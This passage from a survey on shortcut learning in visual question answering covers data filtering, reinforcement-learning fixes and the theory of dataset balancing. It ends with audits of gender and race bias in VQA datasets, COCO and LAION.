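| Nothing | 75.5% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Options with masked words | 75.9% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| New options | 76.2% | 73.7% | 72.2% |
| Images with boxes over objects | 76.1% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Images with objects realistically removed | 76.9% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Full method | 77.3% | 76.1% | 73.7% |

The rows with boxes and with realistic removal use the same added loss, so the comparison shows that the quality of the edit mattered. A box reveals that something is missing, while a realistic edit leaves fewer clues.

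The full method gained 3.3 points on both new test sets, so it helped no more on the one built the same way as the training data. VCR-Fair, the other set, is not completely independent, though, because its selection rule targets the same two biases. Accuracy on the ordinary test set also rose, by 1.8 points. Two other pretrained models, UNITER and VILLA, improved by smaller amounts on all three sets.

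These models may have relied less on the shortcuts than the 66.3% suggests. Even with ordinary training, VL-BERT scored 72.8% on VCR-Fair, only 2.7 points below its usual score, while the word-matching program's score dropped by 17.6 points.

When Wang and colleagues applied only the image part of their method to the learned mixture, its score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 52.0% to 61.0%. The score on "Other" questions rose by only 1.3 points, so most of the gain again came from the questions that are easiest to game.

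### Keeping only some of the training data

Models trained on the SNLI examples that AFLite kept scored much higher on HANS than models trained on a random set of the same size. On the part of HANS where this advantage was largest, its size is uncertain, because the random set's scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 14.7 points.

Other tests showed less consistent gains. The model trained on the filtered set scored 79.1% on stress tests of reasoning, compared with 68.4% for the model trained on the random set and 77.9% for the one trained on the full data. It did slightly worse than the full-data model on tests that add distracting text or spelling errors. On Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote examples to fool models, Le Bras and colleagues first trained on SNLI and then on each round of the Adversarial NLI data. Starting with filtered instead of full SNLI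 data raised accuracy by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points in the three rounds.

It is unclear how much AFLite reduces ordinary accuracy, because the in-domain results for models trained on filtered data come from filtered test sets. The experiments also used text or images alone, so they don't show whether AFLite would make a VQA model use the image.

*VisNec* (2026) selects examples for that purpose. It measures how much the image helps a model predict the correct response:

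visual necessity = loss without the image − loss with the image.

If the image reduces the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, the example scores 1.5. If the loss is 0.5 with or without the image, the example scores zero, because the text is enough. *VisNec* groups similar examples and keeps high-scoring ones from every group, so the selection still covers many kinds of task.

Training on a selected 15% of LLaVA-665K, a large collection of image-and-text instructions, matched the full dataset's average performance on ten benchmarks. On a smaller collection, the selected examples beat the full set by 15.8%. Matching the full dataset doesn't prove that selecting for visual necessity helped, because large datasets can be very repetitive, as the random-removal control on SNLI showed. A random 15% is therefore a more informative comparison than the full dataset.

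### Rewarding correct answers about images

Developers now often train multimodal models by reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct and properly formatted, not on how the model found it.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, from June 2026, uses this method to try to reduce reliance on text. Its benchmark has 540 images from existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image, three based partly on the original question and one on the image alone. All 11 models did worst on the questions based on the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 42.0% on these and 69.3% on the original questions.

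This drop is weak evidence that the models had been relying on the text. Without images, the six open models scored only 5–9% on the original questions, so they had few correct text-only answers to lose. The new questions were also harder, and reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers to new questions written from the image alone.

The researchers then trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on each kind of question, using 440 of the images. Accuracy on the other 100 images rose by 17 to 27 points. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, which the reward encouraged, so they also tested the models on 200 questions from sources not used in the benchmark, including some from ViLP, the test with unlikely images. The untrained model scored 40.9%, and the trained versions 48.6% to 58.4%.

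This transfer suggests that the model learned more than the benchmark's own patterns, but not that it now relies less on text. The main results cover only models trained and tested with images. Training on rewritten versions of the original questions gave the best results on new sources. If the gains came from learning to use the images, questions written from the image alone might have transferred best instead.

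### Testing whether the images taught the model

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues ran the missing control, which was to train models on geometry problems without the diagrams. Their small model had gained more than half as much from training without diagrams as with them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a plain grey canvas in place of every diagram gained 78% as much as it did with real diagrams.

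Training with real images can make a model worse at reading them. In two runs, the smaller model trained on geometry for 400 steps, with its vision component also learning. Its geometry score rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%, but its accuracy on pairs of coordinate plots, where it had to find a named point in both, fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points so that a model would have to look at the image to answer questions about it. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. In one plot, the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in the paired plot the same point is at (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it before reading its position. Without the plots, the untrained model answered 0.3% of the training questions correctly.

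The questions also had to be neither too easy nor too hard. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, the chance that a group of five responses includes both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

This is 94% when p is 0.5 but only 5% when p is 0.01. If every response is wrong, the correctness reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on plots with 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, its accuracy at finding and reading the right point rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. Three controls help to explain why:

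- **Grey test images:** Accuracy fell to zero, so the trained model needed the plots to answer.
- **Grey training images:** With real plots at test, there was almost no gain after 30 steps. Across four repeated runs, models trained on real plots scored 35 points higher on average.
- **Captions added in training:** The images stayed, but a caption supplied enough information to answer from the text. The gain fell from 32 points to 12, although the model earned nearly full reward for correctness.

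The caption result is the most direct evidence that a shortcut in the training data can prevent a model from learning to use the images, because only the text changed while the images and the reward stayed the same.

These tests were built the same way as the training data. Ye and colleagues also tested on two sets of coordinate plots that they had built earlier and separately. Accuracy on pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on one and from 72.8% to 93.7% on the other. On tables and a different style of plot, scores changed by at most 5.3 points. The skill transferred to other coordinate plots, but the study doesn't show that it transfers to photographs.

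Training only on these plots reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. The table shows the effect of mixing the plots with ordinary image questions while keeping the total amount of training constant. The untrained model scored 50.9% on the ordinary test.

| Share of training from constructed plots | Gain on 20-point plots | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
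| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

The one-third mixture kept most of the benefit without making the model worse than it was before training. The model still scored 2.9 points lower than one trained on ordinary questions alone. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one shortcut may leave others that work just as well. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied this in image classification, where a model names what is in a picture without being asked a question. In their UrbanCars dataset, the model classifies a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

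The two cues are independent for each type of car, so both are right in 90.25% of images and exactly one is right in 9.5%. A model that ignores the car and guesses when the cues disagree would score

90.25% + 9.5% / 2 = 95%.

A model that uses either cue alone also scores 95%, so if researchers balance only the backgrounds, the model can switch to the objects without losing accuracy on the training data.

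Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the model mistook other objects for cartons.

Training on images with altered textures, to stop a model from relying on texture, had mixed effects on its reliance on the watermark. It reduced the drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark from 26.7 points to 17.3. But it increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on photographs of cartons from 40 points to 52, a sign that the model relied on the watermark more for that category. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per category, so the 12-point difference amounts to six photographs. Li and colleagues report the same problem in other methods,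 including ones designed to remove shortcuts.

They propose training on a different kind of altered image for each shortcut, and report that this reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once without increasing reliance on others. Researchers have to know the shortcuts in advance to use this method. *MiMu* (2025), which also studies image classification, found that models rely more on some shortcuts than others. Adding a watermark to training images that already had a background shortcut made the model rely less on the background.

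Methods that target a single shortcut get uneven results on VQA-VS. These results are consistent with other shortcuts remaining, but they don't show that removing one shortcut made a model rely more on the others.

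## Theory of what balancing can and cannot remove

Rebalancing is based on the idea that a cue that no longer predicts the answer cannot mislead a model. Since 2021, researchers have worked out when this is true, mostly for text-only tasks.

### When a single word predicts the answer

"Amazing" usually signals a good film review, but "not amazing" doesn't, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. From examples like this, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, should carry any information about the label:

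P(label | feature) = 1 / number of labels.

In such a task, they count every word that predicts the label as an artefact, even if the link also holds in real reviews. Their test for each word is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of examples containing the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. In its training set, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 examples that contain "nobody" and have the label "contradiction", and 13 with other labels. That makes p̂ 0.9945 and

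z = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / 0.00966 ≈ 68.

Gardner's cut-off, which allows for testing 28,000 words at once, works out at about 5.

A weak link can also exceed the cut-off if the word is common. If 36% of the examples containing a word have the same label, z is 1.8 for 1,000 examples and 5.7 for 10,000. Words such as "for" and "to" stand out in SNLI for this reason.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove an artefact. Gardner and colleagues imagine people who think of equal numbers of examples for two labels, then discard a fraction r of those that pair a word with the less expected label. The expected label's share for that word then settles at 1/(2 − r), however large the dataset grows. Visual priming fits this model. "Yes" is right for 98% of the "Is there a clock" questions in the 2015 VQA data, the share that would result if people discarded 98% of the "no" cases.

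The definition suits yes/no questions about images, since the words "Is there a clock" shouldn't determine the answer. It is too strict for open questions, because "What sport" should make "tennis" more likely than "blue". For these, one can ask at most that plausible answers to the same question be equally common.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to treating all predictive words the same way. Some are irrelevant, like a director's name in a film review, because replacing them rarely changes the correct label. Others are necessary, like "not", because replacing them often changes the label, although they don't determine it alone. In their experiments, balancing the labels made a model perform about equally well with and without an irrelevant "!!". Balancing did not have this effect for the number of words two sentences share, which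 is a necessary feature. Most content words in a question about an image are also necessary, while a watermark is usually irrelevant. Balancing should therefore stop a model from relying on the watermark, but the model should still use the words in the question.

Gardner's group also studied datasets made by editing existing examples. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they show that the edits should change the label about half the time for each feature. VQA v2 instead pairs each original photograph with a second one that is meant to change the answer every time. If the answer to a question is "yes" for 90 of the original photographs and "no" for 10, it should be "yes" for 10 of the second photographs and "no" for 90, a reversal much like the one in VQA-CP's test set. The combined data are balanced only because Goyal and colleagues kept the original photographs along with the second ones.

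### Combinations of balanced features

Even when no single word predicts the label, combinations of words still can. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the word pairs and then fail on "not very good".

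The same thing can happen between a question and an image. In this invented dataset, two questions go with each of two photographs.

| Word in the question | Object in the photograph | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella | yes |
| umbrella | sunglasses | no |
| sunglasses | umbrella | no |
| sunglasses | sunglasses | yes |

The word alone and the object alone each give 50% accuracy. A model that says "yes" whenever they match scores 100%.

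Whether matching is a shortcut depends on what the questions ask. Matching is the intended skill if they are "Is there an umbrella?" and "Are there sunglasses?". If they are instead "Is this umbrella weather?" and "Is this sunglasses weather?", the object is only a hint, and a model that relies on matching will be wrong about a parasol on a sunny beach. The table is identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from its counts can tell them apart. Most of VQA-CE's rules combine words with objects, which shows that real data contain many such patterns.

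Information theory has a name for what the table contains. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses a decomposition of the information that an image V and a text L give about an answer Y:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U(V) + U(L) + S.

R is information available from either source, U(V) is available only from vision, U(L) is available only from language, and S, the synergy, requires both. In the umbrella table, R, U(V) and U(L) are zero and S is one bit, under either reading of the questions. High synergy therefore rules out answering from the text alone, but it doesn't establish that a model has the intended skill.

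Low use of image-text combinations is easier to interpret. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) replaced models' predictions with the sum of a separate contribution from the text and one from the image. No such sum can get all four rows of the umbrella table right. Yet across seven image-and-text classification tasks, the change often reduced accuracy little or not at all, even for models capable of using combinations.

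### Balancing the combinations too

Repeating all four rows with the opposite answers would break the matching rule. Each combination would then go with "yes" once and "no" once, so nothing in the table would predict the answer. If matching was the intended skill, this repair would remove it too. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination of features, up to the length of the longest text, always leaves nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the shortcuts and keep the skill.

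This half of the argument is weaker for photographs, which contain far more than the features anyone lists. For the weather questions, researchers could add pictures of umbrellas in sunshine and sunglasses in the rain. The object would stop predicting the answer, but the sky would still show it. For "Is there an umbrella?", they could pair a visible umbrella with the answer "no" only by mislabelling the picture. With correctly labelled images, balancing a combination of features can therefore remove a hint without removing the evidence. The risk of removing evidence is greater with automatic filters such as AFLite, which can discard questions that a model answered by looking at the picture.

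### What happened when researchers balanced the data

Serrano and colleagues tested the first half of the argument on text by reweighting training examples so that thousands of single words became less predictive of the label. They then checked 200 random two-word phrases in each dataset. The table shows how much, on average, the labels' shares among examples containing a word or phrase differ from their shares in the whole dataset. QNLI's labels mark whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP's mark whether two questions mean the same thing.

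| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing the words made the phrases more predictive of the label in all three datasets. Pretrained models fine-tuned on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data still did better when a word had its usual label, though the evidence of bias was weaker than before. Those fine-tuned on the reweighted QNLI data no longer showed clear evidence of bias. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing existing data may not be enough. However, as they acknowledge, reweighting only gives more weight to the same few unusual examples. VQA v2, by contrast, added new photographs.

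For images, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out conditions under which balancing an answer Y against a cue Z is enough. Balancing gives each example the weight

P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

If half the answers are "yes", half the photographs show grass and 45% of the examples have both, those examples get a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. A combination found in 5% of the examples gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5.

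They show that this works if the balanced data meet two conditions. Among examples with the same answer, the relevant part of the image must be unrelated to the cue, and the rest of the image must add nothing that helps predict the answer. They tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether a digit was small or large and the cue was coloured noise at the top of each image. In the test images, the cue was unrelated to the answer.

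| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Colour balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Cue balanced, but a green cross also predicts the answer | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Cue balanced, but colour depends on both the cue and the answer | 67.2% | 0.0% |

In the last row, one colour appears unless the cue and the answer are both zero. Even after balancing, a model that uses only colour is right for three of the four equally common combinations of cue and answer, and always wrong for the fourth. The researchers balanced the cue they recorded, but the visible colour still predicted the answer. The third row is the image version of the problem with phrases. It is the more likely case in photographs, where many objects and backgrounds occur together.

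### Uninformative features and irrelevant ones

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties. A feature is uninformative if knowing it doesn't change the probabilities of the labels. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature in any example leaves the correct label the same. A good predictor should then also give the same answer after the change.

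A feature can be informative about the correct answer, and changing the feature can change that answer, but neither property guarantees the other. Suppose men photographed on grass are standing more often than men photographed elsewhere. Grass is then informative about "Is the man standing?", but replacing it with pavement wouldn't change the correct answer. Even a perfect model that looks only at the man's posture would say "yes" more often for pictures with grass. A correlation between a model's answers and the grass therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the grass.

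The umbrella table shows the reverse. The umbrella is uninformative by itself, but removing it from the photograph changes the correct answer to "Is there an umbrella?" from "yes" to "no", so a model invariant to umbrellas would answer wrongly for one of the two versions.

Balancing changes the first property, which researchers can check by counting. Deciding whether an answer should be invariant to a feature requires understanding the task. Eisenstein argues that counting cannot replace this understanding, and that repairs should target informative features to which the answer is invariant, such as the grass. Nearly all features in ordinary language are informative to some degree. In Eisenstein's simplified model of reviews, making them all uninformative would require, among other things, that exactly half of the positive reviews and exactly half of the negative reviews use negation.

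### The case for keeping true priors

Some regularities in the data come from the world rather than from the people who wrote it. *From Recognition to Cognition* gives the example of fire hydrants, which are usually red. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that people rely on such defaults whenever the context leaves something out, and that a model without them would understand less.

Bayes' rule gives the argument a precise form:

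odds after looking = odds before looking × how much better the image fits one answer than the other.

Suppose bananas are yellow nine times out of ten and otherwise green. If a clear photograph is 900 times more likely to come from a green banana than from a yellow one when both colours are equally common, the actual odds are 100 to 1 for green. If a blurred photograph is only twice as likely to come from a green banana under the same assumption, the actual odds are 9 to 2 for yellow, or about 82%. A model trained on balanced data to treat both colours as equally likely would answer "green" for such blurred photographs and be wrong about 82% of the time.

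Agrawal and colleagues, who created VQA-CP, suggest that future models should fall back on knowledge of the world when they are unsure what the image shows. The balancing in *GQA* (2019) likewise deliberately keeps some real-world tendencies.

Current models do weigh evidence in roughly this way. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models a photograph or document and a passage of text that supported different answers. The models shifted towards the text's answer as the image was blurred, and towards the image's answer as the text was scrambled. A weighted sum of the two kinds of evidence, plus the prior, explained 69–86% of the variation in the models' preferences. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to the models' behaviour, so they don't claim that the models are rational. They also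 varied the evidence but not the priors, so the experiment shows little about how a model treats a green banana.

The usual reply is that exceptions are common. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a model that always calls grass green and the sky blue would be little use in a world with plenty of brown grass and grey skies. Uncertainty also doesn't justify errors on clear pictures. Models often gave the usual count on *CounterCount*'s edited images, which people read almost perfectly. By Bayes' rule, a clear image should have outweighed the prior.

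True priors are also a poor reason to reject balanced tests. A test can pair yellow bananas with green ones to check whether a model uses the image, while the training data keep their natural proportions. Schwartz and Stanovsky exempt social stereotypes from their own argument. They think developers have good reason to stop models from learning stereotypes as defaults, even though balancing can't remove every trace of them.

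They propose three alternatives to further balancing. One is to add examples with richer context, such as negation and sarcasm, so that a model learns when a default doesn't apply. For images, this could mean adding more pictures of unripe bananas and of umbrellas used for shade. This overlaps with balancing, but it aims to teach the exceptions rather than equalise the counts.

Another is to let models abstain or ask for more information. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). If c is 9, the threshold is 90%, so the model should answer for the clear banana and abstain for the blurred one. But being allowed to abstain doesn't stop a model from relying on a strong prior. If 99% of bananas were yellow, the model would be 98% sure of "yellow" from the same blurred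 photograph and would answer.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest giving a pretrained model few or no examples of a task instead of fine-tuning it on a large dataset, which would expose it to fewer of that dataset's accidental patterns. They acknowledge that the model may have learned other such patterns in pretraining, and the blind scores of current multimodal models suggest that this is a real limitation for image questions.

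### How to test a repair

Researchers can use equal counts to check that they changed the data as intended, but to learn how a model trained on that data behaves, they have to change its inputs. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the answer, and sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should. *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) applies both to edited images and reports that training on such edits made models less likely to change their answers wrongly.

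A repair needs to pass both tests. The table shows how three simple models would answer "Is this umbrella weather?" after two edits to a photograph of someone holding an umbrella in the rain.

| Edit | Correct answer | Looks for an umbrella | Always says "yes" | Looks at the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the umbrella, keep the rain | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Keep the umbrella, change rain to sunshine | no | yes | yes | no |

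A model that ignores the picture would pass a test that checks only invariance. For "Is there an umbrella?", the correct answers to the two edits would be swapped, so researchers have to decide what the question requires before they choose the edits.

They also need more than one set of test examples, because each set has its own difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair share most of their words, but one doesn't follow from the other. The model scored 56.2% on the pairs from HANS and 93.6% on those from an ordinary dataset. HANS uses constructions, such as the passive, that were rare in the training data, so the lower score partly reflects unfamiliar grammar.

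Balancing one cue can strengthen others, so the tests should include cues and combinations of cues that the debiasing did not target. Clear and unclear images also need separate scores. On clear images, a model should give the unusual answer whenever the picture shows it. On unclear images, giving the usual answer may be the best choice, so a fair test would keep the answers' natural frequencies and give credit for abstaining.

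## Audits of how gender and race appear in the data

A bias audit of a dataset counts how often different groups of people appear in it and what appears with them. Few datasets record anyone's gender or race, so auditors infer both from words or from how people look, and any mistakes carry over into the counts.

### Five visual question answering datasets

Hirota and colleagues audited five datasets that mostly use COCO photographs: VQA v2, Visual7W, GQA, Visual Genome (which supplied GQA's photographs) and OK-VQA (whose questions require outside knowledge).

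They sorted the questions by gender using two word lists, one with words such as "woman" and "she" and the other with words such as "man" and "he". A question with words from only one list counted as being about that gender, and they left out questions with words from both lists or neither. The labels therefore record how the question's writer perceived someone. The labels are also broad, since "What colour is the woman's umbrella?" counts as a question about a woman. They searched for the words "race" and "ethnicity" to find questions about race.

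| Dataset | Questions about men | Questions about women | Men to women | Questions mentioning race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 111,286 | 56,013 | 2.0 | 619 of 1.7 million |
| Visual7W | 10,641 | 5,030 | 2.1 | 74 of 327,000 |
| VQA v2 | 64,990 | 31,690 | 2.1 | 799 of 658,000 |
| GQA (sample) | 296,242 | 178,518 | 1.7 | 85 of 4.3 million |
| OK-VQA | 868 | 443 | 2.0 | 30 of 14,000 |

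The two-to-one ratio probably comes from the photographs themselves. Hirota and colleagues cite *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), which found more than twice as many COCO images of men as of women, and 9.2 times as many of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people.

The answers differ too. In VQA v2, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. To allow for the larger number of questions about men, Hirota's group calculated a bias score for each answer:

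score = c(men) / (c(men) + r × c(women)),

where c counts how often the answer occurs with each gender and r is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women. A score of 0.5 means that the answer is equally common for both, and 1 means that it occurs only with men. "Skateboarding" scores about 0.87. Many of the answers most closely tied to men are sports, while none of those most closely tied to women are. The women's list includes "wine", "knife" and "cake".

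OK-VQA sorts its questions by topic. Questions about men fall more often under science and vehicles, and those about women under cooking, weather, and a category that combines geography, history and culture. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there are only 443 questions about women, spread over ten topics.

The evidence on race is thinner because the search found only questions that ask about race directly. It also found questions about horse races, which the researchers tried to remove. Among the remaining answers in VQA v2, "White" or "Caucasian" appears 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African". When annotators gave a nationality along with "Black" or "African", it was American about 65% of the time. This may be partly because the researchers counted the term "African American" as a nationality.

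They also read all the questions about race and more than 300 about men and women in each dataset, looking for harmful examples. Some questions were themselves offensive, such as one asking why a girl's skin was so dark. In other examples, annotators had guessed at something the picture didn't show. When asked what two women were talking about, they answered "men", "hair" and "shopping". In another example, the recorded race is "White", although only the person's fingertips are visible.

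Hirota's group found such examples in VQA v2, OK-VQA and Visual Genome, but not in GQA, which has program-generated questions, or Visual7W, whose creators had removed questions that couldn't be answered from the image. This suggests that removing questions without a visible answer also removes many stereotypes. GQA and Visual7W may still contain some, because finding none in a random sample of 300 is consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, or about 150 of Visual7W's questions about men and women.

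### Why repairs for language priors miss this

Of the five datasets that Hirota and colleagues audited, only VQA v2 had clearly been corrected for language priors, through its paired photographs. GQA also has a balanced version, but *GQA* reports that this version has 1.7 million questions. The audit's GQA sample had 4.3 million, so most of them must have come from the unbalanced set.

VQA v2 still contains gender bias after pairing, but whether pairing reduced it is unknown because the audit did not include the 2015 version. No published study appears to have measured social bias in a dataset before and after a language-prior repair. Running the same word lists on both versions of VQA would allow a first comparison.

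Pairing probably changes little about who the questions are about. It keeps each question and adds a second photograph, so a question about a man produces another question about a man. If workers find a second photograph equally often for questions about either gender, a two-to-one gender ratio stays two to one. The invented dataset below is perfectly balanced in the sense VQA v2 aimed for.

| Question | Answer for first photograph | Answer for second photograph |
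|---|---|---|
| What colour is the woman's dress? | red | blue |
| Is the woman wearing a hat? | yes | no |
| What sport is the man playing? | tennis | baseball |
| Is the man holding a bat? | yes | no |

A program without access to the photographs scores only 50%. Yet all the questions about women concern clothes and all those about men concern sport, so "tennis" and "baseball" would both get a bias score of 1.

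AFLite would also leave this dataset unchanged, because none of the answers are easy to predict. In a real dataset, it could remove some stereotypes, for example by cutting some of the questions about men for which "surfing" is too easy to guess. But it would not detect that the dataset had no questions about what sport a woman was playing. VQA-CP v2 reuses VQA v2's questions, so the counts for the whole dataset stay the same.

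Pairing can also swap one stereotyped answer for another. If the first photograph for "What is the woman doing?" shows a woman posing, a second that shows a woman sitting satisfies the rule that the answers must differ. Posing and sitting are both among the most common answers for women in one group of VQA v2 questions, while those for men include surfing, skateboarding and skiing.

### Labelling people in COCO

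Auditing photographs requires labels for the people in them. *REVISE* (2020), which introduces a tool for finding bias in image datasets, takes its labels from COCO's captions. It labels an image male if at least one caption contains "man" and none contains "woman", and female in the reverse case.

Captions can add a stereotype that the photograph doesn't contain. *Fairness in AI Systems* (Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2023), a student-style project done in 2018 and published later, shows COCO pictures of people whose gender isn't visible, such as a distant surfer. Every captioner wrote "man", apparently guessing from the activity. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. Where it does, a count of male surfers based on the captions partly reflects captioners' assumptions about who surfs.

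For the COCO count, workers on Mechanical Turk rated each person's skin colour on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest. The researchers used skin colour as a stand-in for race and acknowledge that this misses other aspects of race, such as how people identify themselves. *REVISE* calls perceived skin tone a "poor proxy for race".

### Hateful and sexual text in LAION

Since about 2021, developers have trained many vision-and-language models on images and text gathered automatically from the web. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images with their alt-text, the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who can't see them. Researchers have used it to train open versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image.

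*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) was the first audit of the collection. The researchers typed ordinary words into the collection's search page, and terms such as "Latina", "Aunty" and "Nigerian" returned pornography. The search page relied on CLIP, so they searched the text directly for words to check whether the data or the search was responsible.

| Word in the alt-text | Matches | With a sexual or offensive term in the text or web address |
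|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.5% |

These percentages are rough. The list of terms included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, and if the search matched parts of words, it would also have found "hot" in "photo". There are no figures for words such as "man" or "European" for comparison. Under LAION's own safety labels, 79% of the flagged "Desi" pairs were rated unlikely to be unsafe. The researchers treat this as a sign that the labels are unreliable, but some of their matches may also have been harmless.

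A later audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a larger collection of about 2 billion pairs. The researchers ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million descriptions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en sample as hateful, aggressive or targeted at a person or group. The second rate is 15% higher, but the researchers report a more cautious increase of about 12%, which compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B-en.

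The researchers conclude that larger datasets make hateful content worse, but two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. LAION-2B-en also accepted image-text pairs that matched less closely, which they mention as a possible cause. The rates depend on a single detector and don't show which groups the hateful text is about.

### Two hundred million labelled people

The most detailed audit of LAION-400M is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers labelled the people in the images as well as searching the text:

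1. A detector drew a box around each person. Boxes with a side under 30 pixels were too small to judge reliably, so they dropped these and kept about 200 million.
2. Three multimodal models labelled the gender and race of people in a sample. The researchers kept mostly the labels on which all three agreed.
3. They trained one classifier for gender and another for race on those examples, then ran both on every box.

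Both classifiers could also answer "unclear", and the one for gender could answer "mixed" if a box contained several people. Two people checked 648 images. On gender, the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed from clothing when a person was mostly hidden. On race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

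Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagreed, for example about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues note that agreement was even lower in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), for which people labelled part of Google's Conceptual Captions, another web collection. The figure from Girrbach and colleagues is higher partly because they used the classifier's labels to choose the images.

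About 42% of the boxes contain men and 35% contain women. The classifier gave no race for more than half of the people. It labelled about 28% White, four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group.

Girrbach and colleagues then compared each demographic group's share of the whole dataset with its share of the images whose alt-text contains one of 63 crime-related words.

| Group | Change in share when a crime word appears |
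|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people labelled Middle Eastern roughly triples. These figures are based on the words that accompany pictures, which may have little to do with what the person pictured did. A caption containing "arrest" could go with a photo of a police officer or a victim, and the word list also includes "battery", which usually appears in descriptions of electronics.

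The labelling method may also strengthen some links. To find training examples for each race, the researchers searched for captions that mentioned related countries and terms. The classifier could have learned to infer race from clothing or surroundings, so a photograph from a war zone might be more likely to be labelled "Middle Eastern". Checking the labels against people's judgements wouldn't rule this out, because people may use the same cues.

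A further analysis had a multimodal model describe each person, then linked topics in the descriptions to groups. "Military" and "firearms" stood out for Middle Eastern men, and "pregnancy" and "flowers" for White women. These links may reflect the model's own stereotypes as well as those in the data. Some are also hard to interpret, such as the strong link between Black women and "volcanic eruption".

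### Who disappears when developers filter the data

LAION-400M's creators filtered its image-text pairs by using CLIP to score how well each text matched its image and discarding pairs below a cut-off. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another web collection, and kept the 30% that matched best.

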